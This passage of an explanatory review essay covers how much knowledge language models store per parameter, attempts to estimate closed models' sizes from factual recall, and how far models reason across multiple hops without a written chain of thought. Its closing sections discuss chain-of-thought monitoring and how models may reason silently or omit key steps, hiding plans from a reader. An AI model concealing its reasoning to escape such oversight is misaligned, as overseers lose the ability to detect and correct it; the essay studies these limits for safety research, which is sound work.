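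The 2-bit and 3.6-bit figures probably differ mainly because they count different things. In random data, every token is new information, and everything the model reproduces counts. The biographies also contain ordinary sentences, which use some of the network's capacity but aren't counted in the ratio. The network also has to connect each value to a name, whatever order the sentences come in. The 2-bit figure is a better guide to how many facts a model can look up, while the 3.6-bit figure is a better guide to how much of its training data it could retain in any form. Morris and colleagues use the 3.6-bit figure to study membership inference, in which an attacker tries to determine whether a text was in the training data.

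Allen-Zhu and Li tested the law they call "universal" only on variants of the Transformer. Part 4.1, the 2025 study that introduced Canon layers, found that some linear models (the family that includes gated linear attention and Mamba2) store about 40% more knowledge than Transformers do. The constant therefore seems to depend on the architecture, and a forecast that treats 2 bits per parameter as a physical limit could be wrong if developers change designs.

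### Estimating the size of closed models

The main use of the 2-bit result in forecasting is an attempt to estimate the size of closed models, which their developers rarely disclose. Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, argues that better training can improve a model's skills without adding parameters, but that an arbitrary fact always takes up space. If so, it should be possible to estimate a model's size from how many facts it knows.

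His test, first published in April 2026, has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, from the capital of Norway to the body of water that receives the Bolshaya Khopa, a river in northern Russia. In a later revision, he dropped 89 questions as ambiguous or wrong and fitted a line to the scores of 93 open-weight models, whose sizes are public. Each tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 percentage points to the score, and size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores.

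Bojie Li uses the same line to estimate a closed model's size from its score. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which corresponds to 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 15 trillion. Estimates in this range are even less certain because the line is based on only two sizes of open model at or above a trillion parameters.

The estimate of trillions of parameters comes entirely from the tendency of larger models to know rarer facts, not from the 2-bit constant. Bojie Li puts the information in a founding year at about 9 bits. If all 1,400 answers contained that much, they would total under 13,000 bits, which would fit into about 6,300 parameters at 2 bits each. The capacity result explains why the tendency might be stable, but a different constant would leave every estimate unchanged.

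How the answers are scored matters much more. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity-checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reproduced the original analysis, which had estimated GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. The scoring subtracted points for wrong answers, but they found that the code raised any negative tier score to zero, contrary to the original paper's description. This raised the scores of small models, which guess a lot, and so inflated the size estimates for large ones. They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Fixing both problems lowered the GPT-5.5 estimate to about 1.5 trillion. Sturb and LawrenceC don't defend that number either, and take the change as evidence that the method is unreliable.

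Bojie Li largely agreed. He replied that he had produced the paper, code and data with AI agents in about four days, and that at present the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". His revision stops penalizing wrong answers, which removes the discrepancy but creates a different bias. A model that declines to answer now scores the same as one that doesn't know. The revised method estimates 236 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.6 trillion for the earlier Opus 4.6, and Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals rather than a smaller model.

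The comparison among open models has held up better. Mixture-of-experts models' scores correlate more strongly with their total parameters than with the parameters active for each token (R-squared 0.67 against 0.41), as Part 3.3 would predict. Sturb and LawrenceC point out that part of this gap arises because the active parameter counts cover a narrow range.

The scores also suggest that real models fall far short of the Wikipedia estimate. The question of when the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded belongs to a tier defined by questions that a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters missed and Kimi K2.5, with about a trillion, got right. If 7 billion parameters have room for all of Wikipedia, models probably miss such facts because they saw them too few times in training, not because they lack space. Bojie Li's data support this. For 78 subjects with English Wikipedia traffic figures, page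 views had a correlation of 0.77 with the share of models that knew the fact.

Bojie Li's most useful result for forecasting is that factual recall at a given model size showed no clear improvement over time. On many benchmarks, small new models match much larger old ones, and other researchers have proposed a "densing law" in which capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months, growing more than tenfold a year. Li tested for such a trend in factual recall across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a given size, scores rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and a tenth of what the densing law implies. The trend was similarly flat in the original data, where the finding held up in every check that Sturb and LawrenceC ran. They add that the densing law was never meant to cover factual recall.

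A trend "indistinguishable from zero" could still include some progress. The upper end of the 95% interval is 0.33 points a month, which would be equivalent to making a model about 1.8 times as large every year. A flat trend also doesn't show that models have reached a capacity limit, because developers may have kept training on similar mixtures of text.

Small models may therefore continue to catch up with large ones in reasoning while remaining behind in what they know without looking it up. The gap in knowledge matters less for a model that can use a search engine. One commenter on Sturb and LawrenceC's post doubts that training models on very obscure facts will remain worthwhile. If developers stop, tests of obscure knowledge will increasingly underestimate the size of new models.

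## How far can a language model reason without writing its steps down?

To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" with only "Yoko Ono", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon without naming him. This is called implicit reasoning, and the question is a two-hop question because the model must identify the performer and then his spouse. A model can do only a limited amount of implicit reasoning because each token passes once through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. A chain of thought gets around this limit because each word the model writes is fed back into the first layer. How far a model gets without one depends heavily on whether the facts are in the prompt (the text the model receives) or only in its parameters.

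### Facts in the prompt

An iGSM problem states all the facts needed to solve it. The models write out the arithmetic but not the plan, so to start with a useful step they have to trace the dependencies back from the question without writing them down. In long problems, this tracing takes many steps.

Ye and colleagues tested how accuracy depends on a network's depth and width. They trained networks of 4 to 20 layers in two sizes, the larger with about twice as many parameters. Within each size, deeper networks had narrower layers. The table shows the average accuracy over all their test sets, which include problems longer than any in training.

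| Layers | Width (smaller size) | Accuracy (%) | Width (larger size) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,344 | 72.2 | 1,920 | 68.6 |
| 8 | 960 | 90.3 | 1,344 | 91.3 |
| 12 | 768 | 91.9 | 1,088 | 92.1 |
| 16 | 640 | 92.5 | 960 | 95.0 |
| 20 | 576 | 94.0 | 832 | 94.7 |

The 20-layer network 576 units wide beats the 4-layer network 1,920 units wide by 25 points, with about half the parameters. On hard problems of 32 operations, with the question placed last, the deeper network scores 87% and the shallower one 27%. But most of the improvement comes between 4 and 8 layers, and the later gains are small enough that differences between training runs could explain some of them.

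Depth hardly affected how many facts a network could store, and OpenAI's original study of scaling laws suggested that a model's shape, including its depth, has little effect on its overall prediction error. Ye and colleagues point out that math is a tiny part of ordinary training text, so an average over all the text could hide depth's effect on math.

"Physics of Language Models" also probed the networks layer by layer to test whether each layer could identify the quantities needed for the answer. These quantities were grouped by their distance from the question, from one link to eight. Lower layers did well only on quantities close to the question, and deeper layers identified ones further away. This is what one would expect if the network works backward from the question as the signal passes through its layers.

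Ye and colleagues add two caveats to this result. If the training solutions spelled out the backward search ("I need X, which depends on Y"), the model would not have to do it silently and could be shallower. Also, *t* steps of silent reasoning do not require *t* layers, because one layer may be able to carry out several steps, perhaps less accurately. We therefore can't use the result to calculate how far a model of a given depth can reason.

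These networks had trained only on iGSM problems. Ordinary web text seems to give much less practice in following links. In Part 4.2, Allen-Zhu tested the models from his large pretraining runs on what he considers arguably the simplest two-hop question. The prompt gives the birth years of three people, then says that each of three new people was born in the same year as one of the first three, without giving the year. The model must then say when one of the new people was born. The prompt is about 100 tokens long, and guessing among the three years scores 33.3%.

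After 1 trillion tokens of training, every model except the 8-billion-parameter Transformers scored within 5 points of guessing. Those Transformers reached about 50%, which is what a model would score if it followed the link a quarter of the time and guessed otherwise. Inserting 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text erased most of their lead. The difficulty came from following the link, because every model was at least 99% accurate when a similarly short prompt stated the person's birth year directly.

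The iGSM models had to trace long dependencies in nearly every problem they trained on, which helps explain why a network of some 100 million parameters can do this while one 80 times larger fails on a single link. Allen-Zhu's slogan for such gaps is "existence is cheap; learnability is everything", meaning that an architecture may be able to express a computation that it never learns in training. He uses the slogan for network components, but it also fits the two-hop result. In his synthetic experiments, Transformers with fewer than 100 million parameters learned multi-hop retrieval almost perfectly when the training data contained examples of it.

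The prompts in his test contained no worked examples, so a model might have failed partly because it didn't recognize the task, although other wordings and answer formats gave similar results.

Frontier models can now follow several links in a prompt. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a table for each link, such as a list of physics Nobel laureates by year, and required an immediate answer. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, the model answered two-hop and three-hop questions perfectly and got more than 75% of four-hop questions right. Greenblatt describes the task as little more than matching strings, but the same is true of Allen-Zhu's test. Outsiders can't tell whether Opus 4.5 does better because it is larger, was trained more or practiced similar tasks.

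### Facts in the parameters

Models find it much harder to reason silently about facts they have stored. In Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li started with a model that had read varied biographies of 100,000 invented people and could state almost anyone's birth date or major. They fine-tuned it on questions about some of the people and tested it on others. The questions were of four kinds:

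- **Retrieval:** What is Anya Briar Forger's birth date?
- **Classification:** Was she born in an even month?
- **Comparison:** Did she major in a luckier field than Sabrina Eugeo Zuberg? (Each of the 100 majors had an arbitrary luckiness score.)
- **Inverse search:** Who was born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton, New Jersey?

Retrieval was nearly perfect when the question asked for a whole attribute. A model could still fail to give the birth year alone, because it had learned to produce the year after the month and day. For classification and comparison, Allen-Zhu and Li compared immediate answers with answers in which the model first wrote down the relevant fact, such as "October". These are the accuracies after fine-tuning on 50,000 people:

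| Question | Baseline (%) | Immediate answer (%) | Fact written first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even birth month? | 50.0 | 95.3 | 99.5 |
| Later birth month than another person? | 54.2 | 85.6 | 99.0 |
| Luckier major than another person? | 50.5 | 53.9 | 99.6 |
| How much luckier? | 1.0 | 1.1 | 98.4 |

The results for months show that a model can learn to operate on stored facts without writing its steps down, but only very inefficiently. With 10,000 people in the fine-tuning data, the model classified only 76% of birth months correctly, although the rule just sorts twelve months into two groups. For majors, a larger model was barely above chance even after 2.5 million training examples.

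Practice with written facts did not carry over to answering without writing them down. When half of the training examples included the written fact, accuracy on the luckier-major question was 99.6% if the model wrote the fact down and 55.0% if it didn't. Writing "Communications; Music" before the answer puts both majors in the prompt, so the model only has to compare them.

Inverse search failed almost completely, regardless of the training method. It improved only when the biographies gave some of the attributes before the name. A study from about the same time called this failure the reversal curse.

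Allen-Zhu and Li found similar weaknesses in GPT-4 in 2023 and suggested that larger models might not overcome them. GPT-4 correctly compared the birth dates of celebrities born between 1900 and 1950 71.1% of the time, although it could state such dates with 99% accuracy. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time but the preceding one only 0.8%. In May 2024, GPT-4 and Llama 3 still failed on selected examples.

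The pessimism about comparisons now looks mistaken. In January 2023, Leo Gao posted a public forecasting question on whether language models would be able, by 2026 and without a chain of thought, to add the atomic number of uranium to Euler's age at death. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got this sum right in all 128 attempts. On a larger set of such sums, they scored 86% and 89% respectively. Adding two stored numbers should be at least as hard as saying which is larger. These tests don't settle whether inverse search has improved, since that failure comes from the order of facts in the training text.

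### Chaining stored facts

In Part 3.2, each question needs one operation on facts the model can look up directly. A two-hop question about stored facts is harder because the model must use the result of one lookup to begin another. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) added a friend and an enemy to each person's synthetic biography. They could then ask for the birthday of someone's friend without naming the friend.

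Their models answered direct questions with up to 97% accuracy. But accuracy on two-hop questions stayed at 1% to 2% for people who had never appeared in a two-hop context in the pretraining data. Increasing the model's size from 124 million to 774 million parameters made no difference. For people who had appeared in such contexts, a GPT-2 model correctly answered up to 76% of the two-hop questions that it hadn't seen in fine-tuning.

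That success was narrow. Accuracy stayed at 2% when pretraining used only sentences that named the friend in the middle, another case in which training on written-out steps did not teach a model to reason without them. Accuracy on three-hop questions never rose above 2% for anyone. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations for particular people instead of a reusable procedure. This seems right, and some of the 76% may come from links between people and their friends' attributes that the model had stored in pretraining.

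Larger models can fail in the same way. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The training data included two-hop questions and answers for 450 such pairs of facts. For another 243 pairs, it contained only the separate facts, and the models were tested on combining them. They did this well with a chain of thought but scored at chance without one.

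The order in which a network stores its facts can't explain this complete failure. If Hay's birthplace is in lower layers than Russ's marriage, the network identifies Hay too late to look up the birthplace, but facts scattered at random would be in the right order about half the time. When Balesni and colleagues forced the marriages into lower layers and the birthplaces into higher ones, the model still failed. They suspect that the internal state that makes a network output "Hay" differs from the one it needs to look up a fact about Hay.

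Two changes to the experiment let Llama 3 8B combine facts some of the time. One was to put the facts together in a training document or in the prompt. The other was to pair an invented fact with a real one. For example, after learning that a fictional person's favorite programming language was Scala, the model could sometimes name the creator of that person's favorite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20% of two-hop questions correctly without a chain of thought. It knew the real fact only about 65% of the time, so even perfect linking would have scored about 65%.

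This is good evidence of implicit reasoning, since no training text connected the fictional person to Scala's creator. It also shows that a model doesn't always need to have seen the person in a two-hop context. Perhaps the middle entity, Scala, matters more. Web text refers to Scala in many indirect ways, which may make facts about it easier for a model to recall, but neither study tested this. Balesni and colleagues cite Part 2.1 of the series on the importance of depth, and Allen-Zhu and Li's work on the reversal curse.

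### Frontier models at the start of 2026

Greenblatt, who builds on Balesni and colleagues and does not cite the series, used only real facts. One of his questions asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. He chose combinations that are unlikely to appear together in training text and designed the questions so that giving the most common answer would score below 5%. Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the separate lookups correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing. The results without a chain of thought were much lower:

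| Model | Two hops (%) | Three hops (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

The trend is clearly upward, although Opus 4 outscored the later Opus 4.5. The highest scores are somewhat uncertain because Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off. To discourage reasoning, Greenblatt wrote the beginning of its answer and counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. He thinks there is a bit less than a 10% chance that hidden reasoning significantly inflated the scores.

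The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro were measured with filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two-hop questions and 18% on three-hop questions. Filler carries no information about the answer, but the network can use the extra token positions for further computation. Greenblatt had earlier found that adding filler or repeating the problem also improved answers to math problems without a chain of thought. In those tests, changing how the prompt described the filler made almost no difference, which suggests that the benefit came from the extra computation and not from the instructions.

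Filler gives a network more computation in parallel without adding layers, so it should help less with long chains. If Gemini 3 Pro followed each link 60% of the time, it would get 36% of three-hop questions right, close to the actual 34%, and about 22% of four-hop questions. But it and all the other models scored at or near chance on four-hop questions, a steeper drop than a constant error rate would predict. This is consistent with a limit on how many lookups a network can perform in sequence, though the four-hop questions may also be harder in other ways. The models did somewhat better at adding several separate facts, which they can look up in parallel.

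### What a reader of the chain of thought can learn

Alignment researchers care about these limits because people can read a chain of thought. If a model can't do hard reasoning silently, any complicated plan has to appear at least partly in its text, where a person or another model could notice it. Balesni and colleagues chose two-hop questions because, if models couldn't silently combine even two facts, that would have been strong evidence that more complex reasoning must be written down. They found no such general inability.

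The evidence still supports a weaker version of the hope. Theorists have proved that Transformers cannot solve certain problems without a chain of thought, although Balesni and colleagues doubt that these proofs imply much about practical limits for models with more than a hundred layers. Greenblatt's more concrete results show that, at the start of 2026, leading models still needed to write their steps to chain four unrelated facts from memory. Newer models can probably do more without writing their steps, so this limit is not a lasting safety margin.

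A model that has to write down some of its reasoning may still leave out important parts. The iGSM models write down every calculation but choose which quantities to calculate without writing down how, so a reader can check the arithmetic without learning how the model made that choice.

Tests that chain unrelated trivia together may also underestimate how well models reason silently in practical work, where the relevant facts are often in the prompt or closely associated in the training data. Balesni and colleagues therefore recommend testing oversight directly by having models carry out realistic tasks while another model monitors their chains of thought.

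Part 2.1 suggests that more layers would reduce how much a model needs to write, at least when the facts are in the prompt. Training models to reason without writing their steps may matter more. Allen-Zhu advises developers to add two-hop examples early in pretraining to make models better at reasoning. If this works, models will also be able to do more of that reasoning without writing it down. Experiments by Karmim and colleagues suggest that for stored facts the benefit might not extend beyond the entities in the examples, but the iGSM models did learn a procedure that worked on new problems.

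Changing the architecture could remove the constraint more directly. A looped network sends its state through the same layers several times before it produces a word, so it can take more steps in sequence without writing anything. A limit measured on ordinary Transformers would not carry over to it.
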